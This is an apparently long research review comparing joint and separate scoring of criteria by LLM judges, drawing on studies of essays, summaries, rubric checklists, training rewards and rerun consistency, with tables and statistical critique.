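Bold marks the four significant changes. All six checklist results are at parity.

The essay gains are the study's strongest evidence for joint scoring, but the judges were bad at this task in either format. With joint scoring, Luna's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 20.0% and Gemini's from 29.8% to 35.9%, while a human rater matched the rounded average of the other raters 51.4% of the time. The judges scored the essays much too low, and Luna's and Gemini's scores were slightly higher in the joint runs. Almost half of the human averages fell exactly between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch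 rounded these up. Somewhat higher scores could therefore match the labels more often without distinguishing good essays from bad ones any better.

Luna's gain from scoring all the traits in one prompt also varied by trait. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion (how well an essay holds together).

Joint scoring lowered Luna's accuracy on LFQA from 71.6% to about 66%, and its weighted kappa from 0.51 to 0.39. A simple rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer reaches 68.1% accuracy, so Luna went from just above that rule to just below it. This loss is fairly convincing, because separate scoring was more accurate on 26 of the answers and joint scoring on only 7. Gemini's loss on HelpSteer2 is weaker evidence, since it is no longer statistically significant after correction for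 the number of comparisons. In both formats, Gemini was also less accurate there than a predictor that always gives the same answer.

Pooling the nine datasets suggests a small advantage for joint scoring, but the essays account for it:

| Judge | All nine datasets | Without ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 (+0.4 to +2.6) | −0.5 (−1.9 to +0.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 (+0.5 to +2.3) | −0.7 (−1.6 to +0.3) |
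| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 (−0.7 to +1.4) | +1.2 (−0.1 to +2.5) |

Each essay has six trait scores, so ELLIPSE accounts for 1,548 of the roughly 5,000 pairs, or 31%. Luna's 5.9-point gain on the essays adds about 1.8 points to its pooled result, and its 0.5-point loss on the other 69% of pairs subtracts about 0.3, which leaves a pooled gain of 1.5. Gemini shows the same pattern. DeepSeek did slightly worse on the essays with joint scoring, so its average improves without them. The study's pooled figures therefore depend heavily on how many essays are in the sample.

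Weighted kappa also differs little overall between the two formats. Rao and Callison-Burch report it for each dataset with rating scales, averaged over the three LLM judges and Jev, a decision model whose verdicts were the same in both comparisons. Joint scoring changed that average by at most 0.03 on any of the seven datasets. On the essays it rose from 0.18 to 0.21, a modest gain compared with the increase in accuracy.

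The joint runs took place eight days after the separate ones, under model names that don't specify a fixed version, so an unannounced update could have caused some of the changes. The study also has no news summaries, and the longest text scored on rating scales was 1,114 words, so it can't show whether these newer judges would avoid Llama's loss on SummEval.

### Other tests with the same model

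In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a task close to summarisation in which a system finds documents relevant to a question and writes an answer from them. People and GPT-4o wrote answers of about 250 words from the same search results. GPT-4o then compared 377 pairs of answers, each in both orders, on seven qualities, including logical coherence, breadth of coverage and overall quality. In one setup it judged all seven qualities in a single call, and in the other it judged each quality in its own call. Both setups used temperature 0.

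Agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was close to zero in both formats:

| Quality | Together | Separately |
|---|---|---|
| Topical correctness | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Logical coherence | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Stylistic coherence | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Broad coverage | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Deep coverage | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Internal consistency | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Overall quality | 0.06 | 0.09 |

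More surprisingly, each of the seven qualities had a higher average correlation with the other six when the qualities were judged in separate calls. The mean was 0.81 with separate calls and 0.74 with a joint prompt. Gienapp and colleagues suggest that listing all the qualities in one prompt helps the model distinguish them. This is plausible, since a prompt that covers only which answer is easier to follow doesn't indicate that depth of coverage is judged separately. However, the joint verdicts also changed more often when the answers swapped places. If these changes affected some qualities and not others, they would lower the correlations even if the model were no better at distinguishing the qualities.

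This result is the opposite of what anchoring predicts and of what Sunkavalli found with essays, where separate calls mostly lowered residual halo. It shows that moving to separate calls can increase the correlation between criteria. But it comes from one 2024 model that hardly agreed with people, so it isn't strong evidence that joint prompts generally make scores less correlated.

In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), several models scored academic English by graduate students writing in a second language. The models tended to agree slightly more with human assessors on nine criteria when they scored each criterion separately, but the scores from the different formats were so close that the paper averages them for its main analysis. The human assessors had scored the nine criteria one after another, and the paper takes the result as a hint that they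 still judged each one independently. The small difference in agreement could have other causes, so that conclusion doesn't follow.

*Multi-Crit* (2025) repeats the comparison with judges that can read images as well as text. The judges chose the better of two responses on each criterion. Both formats used the same settings, and the joint prompt included an instruction to treat each criterion separately. Joint scoring affected the models unevenly. According to the paper, this is because verdicts written in one reply depend on one another, which makes a model more likely to favour the same response on every criterion. The task is further from summaries and dialogue, but the uneven effect fits the results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

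### Why G-Eval and LLM-Eval can't settle it

G-Eval scores each criterion in a separate prompt and LLM-Eval scores them all in one, but the two papers don't report correlations with human ratings for any of the same criteria, even on the dialogue data they share. LLM-Eval scored the Topical-Chat and PersonaChat replies on six qualities but compared only the overall score with human ratings. G-Eval reports correlations on Topical-Chat for specific criteria such as naturalness and engagingness.

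For summaries, agreement with people depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. When Gao and colleagues changed only the instructions in their joint prompt, ChatGPT's correlation with people changed markedly, especially at system level. More detailed instructions mostly didn't help, though adding only the definitions brought modest gains in a few cases. Their basic prompt also replaced "consistency" with "faithfulness", because a model without a definition might misread "consistency". Another study's consistency score could therefore measure something slightly different.

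Human raters and LLM evaluators can also be given different tasks. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that SummEval's human raters saw five summaries of an article at once and could compare them, while LLM evaluators usually score one summary at a time or choose between two.

How the software obtains the score also matters. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) checked the position in the reply where G-Eval reads its probabilities, using seven models on all four SummEval criteria. The most probable next token was not a permitted score in any of the 44,800 judgements. G-Eval still calculates a score, but from tokens that the model was less likely to produce at that position. A study that lets the model write its score could get a different result from the same prompt.

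When Li and Chaturvedi had Llama score one criterion per call, its agreement with people was about 20 points higher if it analysed the text first than if it used G-Eval's number-only prompt. Agreement was 46.1 rather than 25.9 on SummEval, and 53.3 rather than 34.1 on Topical-Chat. These gaps are roughly four times the largest difference between joint and separate scoring in the same study. If one paper scored criteria separately with the number-only prompt and another used a joint prompt with analyses, joint scoring would look far better for reasons unrelated to the number of criteria.

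### Equal agreement with different errors

Two judges can agree with people equally well on every criterion and still make very different errors. Suppose that human scores for coherence and consistency are uncorrelated and vary equally, and write them as $c$ and $f$. Three invented judges add something to each score that varies as much as the human scores do:

- The blending judge adds the other quality, so both of its scores are $c + f$.
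- The noisy judge adds unrelated random errors, which gives $c + e_1$ and $f + e_2$.
- The halo judge adds the same misjudgement of the text to both, which gives $c + h$ and $f + h$.

All three have a correlation of 0.71 with people on each criterion. The other correlations are as follows:

| Judge | Between its two scores | With the human total | With the human difference ($c - f$) |
|---|---|---|---|
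| Blending | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| Noisy | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Halo | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The blending judge ranks texts perfectly by total score, but its two scores are always equal, so they don't show whether a summary's problem is its structure or its facts. The halo judge always identifies the weaker quality, because its misjudgement cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. In the total, however, that misjudgement counts twice. Real judges mix all three kinds of error, so a high cross-criterion correlation can't show whether the total or the individual scores are at fault. CorrGap detects blending, but not a misjudgement unrelated to how even the text's quality is across criteria.

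Blending the criteria does little harm when systems are ranked by their total scores. Errors that vary randomly from text to text also matter less in these rankings, because averaging over hundreds of texts removes most of them. Averaging does not remove a bias towards one system's style in either format. Feuer and colleagues' chatbot rankings fit this pattern, as they hardly changed with separate scoring.

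When a model scores single texts, a total is more accurate if the criterion scores behind it contain different errors. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) tested this on whole FED conversations. For two open models, Chimera and Baize, combining the scores for specific qualities gave a significantly better overall judgement than asking for an overall score directly. These two models' criterion scores were less alike than those of Tulu-13B and PaLM 2 Bison, some of which correlated above 0.90. The paper suggests that combining such similar scores adds little. It doesn't compare scoring in one prompt with scoring in separate prompts, and its models are from 2023, but the principle applies to both formats.

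Blending matters much more when someone wants to find a particular weakness. Suppose a chatbot reply deserves 5, 5, 5 and 1 on four criteria. A judge that moves every score halfway towards the average of 4 would give it 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 2.5. The total is still 16, but the lowest score has risen from 1 to 2.5, so a developer looking for replies with one serious fault might miss this one. The same problem affects any measure based on the lowest score, such as the one Luo and colleagues use for user preferences.

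Average agreement is misleading for Qwen on Topical-Chat. Joint scoring raised its overall agreement with people from 49.1 to 52.0, but lowered it from 45.4 to 43.5 on the half of the replies whose quality varied most across criteria, where separate criteria are most useful. Adding CorrGap to the figures for that half gives a rough estimate for the remaining replies, which were more even in quality. Agreement on those rose from about 55 to 61.

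On uneven texts from all four datasets, joint scoring lowered Qwen's average agreement from 32.5 to 30.9 but barely changed Llama's (32.8 to 32.5) or Gemma's (32.0 to 32.1). On uneven news summaries, it lowered Llama's agreement from 29.9 to 25.9 and Qwen's from 28.4 to 26.4, while Gemma scored 29.2 in both formats. These figures suggest that separate scoring is better for diagnosing faults in news summaries with Llama and, by a smaller margin, with Qwen.

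## Long checklists of yes-or-no items

A checklist replaces a few broad ratings with many narrow questions. An LLM evaluator might decide whether a travel script recommends a length of stay for every destination, instead of rating the script's relevance from 1 to 5. The length-of-stay item comes from *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models judge such items.

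A coherence rating sums up a whole text, so a judge that misses one muddled sentence can still give the right score. A checklist item often depends on a single passage, or on something being absent from the entire text, and a judge that overlooks the passage gets the item wrong. Each item also needs its own evidence, so finding the recommended stay in Rome doesn't help a judge decide whether the script has a friendly tone. Even a judge that gets each item right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 20 items on a list right only 36% of the time.

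With joint scoring, the model has to find evidence for every item within one reply, so it may search less carefully for some. But separate calls don't prevent careless checking. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, looked at mistakes that strong models made with one item per call. Some accepted partial evidence, and others added requirements the item didn't contain. In one case, a table row had to give a study's title, its F-test and its industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the market, the study period and the main conclusion.

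### The RubricEval comparison

Pan and colleagues collected instructions from existing benchmarks, along with checklists that people had written or verified. They had open-weight models respond to the instructions, then tested whether judges could tell which items each response met. On a subset of this data, they compared judging each item in a separate call with judging the whole checklist in one call, with and without reasoning before the verdict.

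They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of met items the judge marks as met and the percentage of unmet items it marks as unmet. Guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Reasoning first | Separate calls | Whole checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 69.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 77.4 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 75.5 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 82.2 | 70.4 |

Separate calls were 7 to 12 points more accurate than whole-checklist calls, and reasoning added 7 to 9 points in either format. For Qwen, a whole-checklist call with reasoning was about as accurate as separate calls without it.

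The advantage of separate calls depended heavily on the type of instruction. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 gained 25.6 points on conversations with several turns but only 1.8 on responses governed by a system prompt (standing instructions for the whole conversation). Qwen gained 15.9 and 0.4 points on the same two types. The checklists averaged only 4.8 items across the source benchmarks, so these results don't show what happens with 50 or 100.

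Pan and colleagues also measured how much a model's benchmark score depends on the choice of judge. GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 graded the same responses from Qwen2.5-7B. With the whole checklist in one call and no reasoning, the scores ranged from 55% to 80%, a spread of 25 points. With separate calls and reasoning, they ranged from 62% to 74%, a spread of 12 points. Because the second setup added reasoning as well as separate calls, the whole reduction can't be attributed to separate calls. The smaller spread also doesn't show that the judges became more accurate, only that their scores were closer together.

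### A benchmark of disputed items

The way Pan and colleagues chose their items probably exaggerates the advantage of separate calls. Four judges, including GPT-4.1, first graded each checklist in a single call, and Pan and colleagues discarded every item on which all four agreed. The benchmark therefore contains only items that at least one judge got wrong when grading the whole checklist at once.

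Suppose a judge is equally accurate in both formats, getting 100 of 1,000 items wrong in each, but the two sets of errors don't overlap. A benchmark built from items that caused trouble in the whole-checklist pass will include many of that format's errors and few of the errors from separate calls, so separate calls will look much better than they are.

The labels are another problem. The four judges re-examined each disputed item individually and gave their reasons. If they now agreed, the item went into an "easy" set with their verdict as its label. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. If these two agreed, the item went into the "hard" set.

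GPT-4.1 therefore helped to write the easy labels while judging one item at a time with reasons, which is almost exactly the method that later scored best. The results with reasoning reflect this:

| Items | Qwen2.5-32B: separate | Qwen2.5-32B: whole checklist | GPT-4.1: separate | GPT-4.1: whole checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.0 | 77.2 | 95.7 | 79.8 |
| Hard | 62.8 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 59.0 |

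GPT-4.1's 95.7% mostly shows that it agrees with its own earlier verdicts. Qwen was not one of the four judges, so its gain of nearly 11 points on the easy items is better evidence, although the selection of items still favours separate calls. On the hard items, where the four judges had disagreed in both formats, the advantage of separate calls shrinks to 4 or 5 points. For hard items about system prompts, the whole-checklist format was more accurate, by about 6 points for Qwen and 4 for GPT-4.1.

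In a check of 160 items, people agreed with 85.0% of the labels, but accurate labels can't correct for a biased choice of items.

Pan and colleagues' selection of items could also explain why Rao and Callison-Burch, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that the two formats performed equally well for GPT-5.6 Luna on the RiceChem checklists. Pan and colleagues kept 3,486 of 20,685 items, or about 17%. If separate calls are 7 to 12 points more accurate on those items and no better on the rest, the gain over all items is only 1 to 2 points. Separate calls may therefore make very little difference over a whole checklist, even if they help a lot on contentious items.

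### Item-by-item calls against a single grade

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, appears to support the opposite conclusion. It recommends a "single rubric" as the default, where the judge reads the full scoring guide in one call and returns one overall score. In the study's "list-of-items" method, the judge scores each item 0 or 1 in a separate call, and the software adds up the results.

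The comparison used two biology benchmarks. BioTAQ has 48 written answers, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items, which three biologists with doctorates graded. TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, which experts graded from 0 to 6. The table shows the average distance from the expert score as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. The number before each arrow is for the single rubric, and the number after it is for item-by-item grading.

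| Judge | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 → 0.155 | 0.060 → 0.081 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.041 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.105 → 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.038 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.045 → 0.076 |

Item-by-item grading reduced the error on BioTAQ for the three smaller models and increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On TwistDNA it increased the error for all five models. Apart from Haiku's improvement, the differences on BioTAQ are small compared with the margins of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. They advise considering item-by-item calls for small models or long lists, and checking the results against those from the single rubric.

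The single rubric never produces a verdict on each item, so this study doesn't test joint scoring. Nor does the rubric's success show that a model can reliably fill in a whole checklist in one reply. A total can also be correct even when some verdicts are wrong, since wrongly accepting one item cancels out wrongly rejecting another.

The evidence on long lists is also limited. On BioTAQ, the error of item-by-item grading fell as the lists grew, but there is only one question at each list length from 17 to 22 items. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because one wrong verdict shifts the total by 25% of the scale on a four-item list but only 5% on a twenty-item list, and errors in opposite directions are more likely to cancel when there are more items.

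Dev and colleagues also tested "criteria decomposition", in which a language model splits a general scoring guide into new criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm sets their weights using synthetic examples. With GPT-4.1, this raised the error from 0.098 to 0.235 on HarmBench, which covers harmful requests to chatbots, and hardly changed it on student essays (0.134 to 0.136). But decomposition changes which criteria the judge assesses and how their scores are combined, so the poor HarmBench result may come from badly chosen subcriteria or weights. It therefore isn't evidence against using separate calls for items that people have already written.

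### Accuracy as the list grows

The best way to test the effect of list length is to give a judge the same items in groups of different sizes and compare its verdicts with human ones. Peng and colleagues come close to this, using research reports that average about 7,100 tokens and logs of AI coding agents that average about 49,400. They compared one item per call with up to four per call for the reports and up to five for the logs.

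On the reports, the changes in balanced accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. Five of the six judges lost more with three items per call than with four, so the losses don't grow steadily with the list. On the coding logs they were enormous. These are the changes for four of the judges, in points relative to separate calls:

| Items per call | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Seed 2.0 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
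|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.9 | −20.0 | −1.9 | −8.9 |
| 3 | −19.3 | −25.6 | −11.5 | −27.8 |
| 4 | −23.0 | −31.3 | −15.7 | −26.0 |
| 5 | −35.4 | −19.7 | −25.8 | −31.6 |

Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to the effort of making several decisions over one long log, where the evidence is scattered across edits, tool calls and failed attempts. This is plausible, but the losses are suspiciously large. Kimi scored 84.3 on the full set of coding items with separate calls, so a loss of 31 points would leave it close to guessing. Peng and colleagues assigned random verdicts when the software couldn't read a judge's reply. If the longer replies were more often malformed, some of the loss comes from formatting errors.

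The experiment also used a small sample, a fifth of the benchmark, or about 169 coding items. At the benchmark's usual rate, only about 29 of these would be unmet, spread over four categories that count equally towards the score. If a category has three unmet items, one extra mistake on them lowers the overall score by about 4 points. Joint scoring probably hurts accuracy on these logs, since every judge did worse with four or five items per call, but the estimates of how much are unreliable.

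A judging agent that can go back to the evidence may handle a long checklist much better. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, tested a judge called Gandalf on spreadsheets, slides and other files that AI agents had produced for 24 investment-banking tasks. Each task has 67 to 128 checklist items, and practising bankers gave verdicts on them. Gandalf can open the files and run checks for each item before it answers.

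The measure, F1 on unmet items, combines the share of unmet items that the judge finds with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are correct. Gandalf graded each list in two sessions of roughly 34 to 64 items each. Using Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 0.864, compared with 0.852 for the best of three existing verifiers. Two of the three use a separate call for each item. Good accuracy is therefore possible with a long list, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of list length because Gandalf also inspects the files differently from the other verifiers.

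*FinResearchBench II* (2026) puts about 100 items about a financial report into one ordinary prompt. In three runs of the same prompt, the judge gave identical verdicts on 91% of the items. This shows that such long lists are workable, but not that the verdicts are correct, because a judge can overlook the same item in all three runs.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested several settings of their grading software, which sends each criterion in its own call. They varied the order of the answer options, the worked examples and the number of judges, but not the number of items per call.

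### Checklists as training rewards

Developers also use checklists to train models on questions that have no single correct answer. Gunjal and colleagues did this for medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A judge checks a response against each item, and the software turns the verdicts into a reward:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if the judge marks item $k$ as met and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the item's weight. Items that describe faults have negative weights, so a judge that marks too many items as met can raise or lower the reward.

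*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judging each checklist item in a separate call with judging the whole checklist in one call on this data. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, and a majority vote of three larger models supplied the reference verdicts. Judging the whole checklist in one call was less accurate in seven of eight combinations of judge, trained model and subject.

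The effect was much larger for the 3B judge than for GPT-OSS-20B. The 3B judge marked more items as met when given the whole list, and the increase was greatest in the early and middle parts of the list and smallest near the end. This fits RAND's suggestion that small models benefit most from separate calls.

These errors can remove the differences in reward that training depends on. The training method in this study, GRPO, generates eight responses to each question and learns from the differences between their rewards. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. On the science questions, with the 3B judge and Qwen3-1.7B as the model in training, the share of groups of eight with identical rewards rose from 2.6% with separate calls to 33.8% with whole-checklist calls. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, it rose only from 4.3% to 7.6%.

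The trained models differed less than these figures might suggest. Training with whole-checklist calls gave the higher average test score in 6 of 16 comparisons, and many of the differences were within the variation between runs. In another test, where the judge and the model being trained were both 7B models, each format did better in two of four comparisons.

### Screening the list and rechecking disputes

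The procedure that Pan and colleagues used to label their benchmark suggests a compromise between the two formats:

1. Several judges from different model families each grade the full checklist in one call.
2. The software accepts every verdict on which they all agree.
3. The judges recheck each disputed item in its own call and give reasons.
4. A stronger model or a person settles any remaining disputes.

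With four judges and 40 items, separate scoring takes 160 calls. If the judges disagree on eight items after the first pass, the compromise takes 4 calls for that pass and 32 for the rechecks, or 36 before any final arbitration.

Pan and colleagues didn't test this as a grading method, and they discarded the items that passed the first screen. They did test parts of it on 506 human-labeled items. When all four judges agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. On the disputed items, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time. Having two stronger models review the judges' reasons and agree on a verdict raised this to 85.4%. These were individual items, so the 96.6% doesn't show how often four judges reading a full list all overlook the same thing.

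Using different models should help because their mistakes often differ. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in separate calls and found an average overlap of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. An error by one judge will often show up as a disagreement between judges. Running the same judge several times is a weaker check. GPT-OSS-120B gave the wrong verdict in most of nine runs on about a fifth of the coding items, so repeated runs would often agree on the wrong answer.

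A related result supports rechecking difficult items individually. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) studied prompts in which a model grades many independent texts at once. On the harder tasks, even a majority vote over fifteen random groupings disagreed with single-text verdicts on 8.4 to 17.8% of decisions. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous cases one at a time. Their prompts combine different texts, not different questions about one text, so the percentages may not carry over to checklists.

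The main danger of the compromise is that every judge makes the same error in the first pass, because a unanimous verdict doesn't trigger a recheck. Rechecking a random sample of the unanimous verdicts in separate calls, ideally with human labels for comparison, would show how often such errors occur.

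## Consistency and score drift

An evaluator's scores for unchanged texts can move in three ways. Two identical requests can return different scores, which is rerun disagreement. Switching from separate to joint scoring can raise or lower the average score. The switch can also change which texts or criteria score well, even if the average stays the same. In this invented example, a model scores five summaries for consistency:

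| Summary | Separate call | Same call repeated | Joint prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Average** | **3.0** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

Repeating the separate call changed two of the five scores. The joint prompt's scores differed from those of either separate run on four summaries, but the average score was the same in all three runs.

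*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) includes an example of this. Qwen3-14B scored a chatbot's answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. It gave 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability in separate calls, and 4, 2 and 4 in a joint prompt. The total was 10 both times, but only the joint scores suggest that the answer's main problem is factual accuracy.

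### Repeating the same request

In an older baseline measurement, Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4's repeated ratings of SummEval summaries agreed with one another less than different human annotators' ratings did. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.587 for GPT-4 and 0.659 for the annotators.

How closely a model's scores agree across reruns also depends on the criterion. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 repeated their coherence and consistency ratings of SummEval summaries reliably, but had very low alpha on fluency. Alpha can be low even when few scores change. If almost every summary gets a 5 for fluency, little disagreement is expected by chance, so a few changed scores are enough to bring alpha down.

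A hosted model can give different results for the same prompt even at temperature 0. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard requests, and ran the same instructions three times at temperature 0. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Between any two runs, however, an average of 21.2% of the requests changed between a win, a tie and a loss. From the first run to the second, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so most of the changes cancelled out. Ties were the least stable, with 43.4% changing on a rerun, compared with about 5% of strong preferences.

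*ListQA* (2026) reports a similar result for scores of single answers. GPT-OSS-120B graded 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Each model's average score varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 10 to 14% of the answers got different scores across the five runs. This judge is stable enough to rank the three models, but less reliable for deciding whether a particular answer passes.

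*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that high rerun agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. For example, a judge that gives every text a 3 regardless of quality has perfect rerun agreement.

### Format changes compared with reruns

When Rao and Callison-Burch switched from separate to joint scoring, 24.3% of GPT-5.6 Luna's verdicts changed, along with 11.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's and 22.6% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's. To estimate how many would have changed without the switch, they repeated the joint requests for about a tenth of the texts (106 texts and 529 verdicts), and 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts changed, respectively.

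The fair comparison uses the same texts for both figures. On the repeated texts, Rao and Callison-Burch compared the separate run with each of the two joint runs and averaged the results. They then subtracted the rate of change between the joint runs, which leaves the cross-format excess. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed, and the excess in percentage points with its 95% interval:

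| Judge | Separate against joint | Joint rerun | Cross-format excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.3 | 13.8 | 9.5 (6.1 to 12.7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.9 | 7.4 | 3.5 (0.7 to 6.4) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.4 | 12.1 | 10.3 (6.5 to 14.1) |

All three intervals exclude zero, so more verdicts changed between the separate run and the joint runs than between the two joint runs. But the format may not be the only cause, because both joint runs took place eight days after the separate run.

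The excess also depends on which reruns serve as the baseline. Suppose a model gives a text the score $k$ with probability $p_k$ in separate calls and $q_k$ in joint ones. Two runs in different formats disagree with probability $1 - \sum_k p_k q_k$. Two separate runs disagree with probability $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, and two joint runs with probability $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$. Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from the cross-format rate leaves

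$$\text{excess} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

Yorke takes the rate at which joint and separate scores disagree and subtracts the average of the two formats' rerun disagreement rates. The excess is zero only if both formats give the text the same distribution of scores. Rao and Callison-Burch subtracted only the joint rerun rate, which makes the excess too large if separate calls are noisier than joint ones.

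They also repeated the separate calls for the same 106 texts eight days after the originals, and 16.4% of Luna's verdicts changed, along with 3.0% of Gemini's and 19.6% of DeepSeek's. If the average of both rerun rates is used as the baseline, the excess becomes roughly 8, 6 and 7 points, respectively.

For DeepSeek, a good part of the remaining excess may come from the eight-day gap between runs. Across that gap, switching formats changed only about 3 percentage points more of its verdicts than repeating the separate calls did. The repeat matched the original run on only 80.4% of verdicts, although the requests were identical. It matched other runs from the later date, which requested medium or high reasoning effort, on more than 86%. DeepSeek's requests went through OpenRouter, which passes them to different providers, and the mix of providers had changed between the two dates.

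These figures don't show that either format is more repeatable. Joint reruns changed fewer verdicts for Luna and DeepSeek, but the separate-prompt runs were eight days apart, so the models could have changed between them. Gemini's separate verdicts were more stable than its joint ones despite the gap. In a spot check of 82 of Luna's ratings, two separate-prompt runs agreed on 86.6%, compared with 83.7% for its two joint runs on a larger sample from the same datasets. Comparing the formats properly would require same-day reruns of both on the same texts, which no published study appears to have done.

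Even if scores change equally often on a rerun with joint and separate prompts, the changes may be distributed differently across texts. Suppose each of four scores has a 10% chance of changing. If the changes are independent, as in separate calls, about 34% of texts have at least one changed score. If all four scores in a joint reply always changed together and in the same direction, only 10% of texts would be affected, but their totals would move much further.

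### Shifts in the average and between traits

The format changed the most verdicts on ELLIPSE, the essays by learners of English. An offset is the judge's average score minus the human average, so a negative offset means that the judge is too strict. These are Rao and Callison-Burch's results on the five-point scale:

| Judge | Offset, separate | Offset, joint | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
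| GPT-5.6 Luna | −1.28 | −1.05 | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.77 | −0.67 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −1.16 | −1.22 | 32.2% |

Joint scoring moved Luna's and Gemini's scores towards the human level and DeepSeek's slightly away from it. Rounding half-way human averages up accounts for about 0.23 points of every offset, but it affects both formats equally, so it doesn't explain the shifts.

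DeepSeek's average score moved by only 0.06 points, although almost a third of its scores changed. If every change was by one level, about 19% of the scores fell and 13% rose. Differences between repeated runs can account for only part of these changes, since repeating the joint request changed 17.3% of DeepSeek's scores on the 26 essays in the repeat sample.

The effect also varied between traits. With separate calls, Luna was 31 points more accurate on cohesion than on syntax. With the joint prompt, its accuracy fell on cohesion and rose on syntax, leaving a difference of only 2 points. This may be because the joint prompt made Luna's trait scores more alike, but accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

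The kind of error a judge makes can change even when its accuracy doesn't. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models on deciding whether answers to difficult questions were correct. More detailed prompts hardly affected accuracy, but the share of errors in which a model accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. The study didn't compare joint and separate scoring, but a joint prompt also changes how much instruction the model reads.

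### Adding or removing a criterion

A joint prompt can drift when someone edits its list of criteria. The most direct evidence comes from *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, which tested four open-weight models. Each model judged a criterion in its own call and then in joint prompts with randomly chosen criteria for the same text. The table shows the percentage of scores that differed from the separate call on ResearchQA, a set of answers to scientific questions rated from 0 to 4:

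| Judge | 2 criteria in the prompt | 4 criteria | 8 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 | 19.7 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.3 | 24.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2 | 26.1 | 26.0 |

Adding a second criterion to the prompt changed 13 to 21% of the scores. Going from two criteria to four changed more of them, but going from four to eight made little further difference. The columns don't cover exactly the same answers, because the eight-criteria column can include only answers with at least eight criteria. Random variation explains very little of the change, since repeated runs agreed on at least 98% of verdicts.

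Even adding criteria from unrelated conversations to the prompt changed 23 to 27% of the scores on ResearchQA and 10 to 25% on the yes-or-no items of HealthBench. Reordering the existing criteria changed about as many scores on ResearchQA, so these shifts may not depend on the content of the added criteria.

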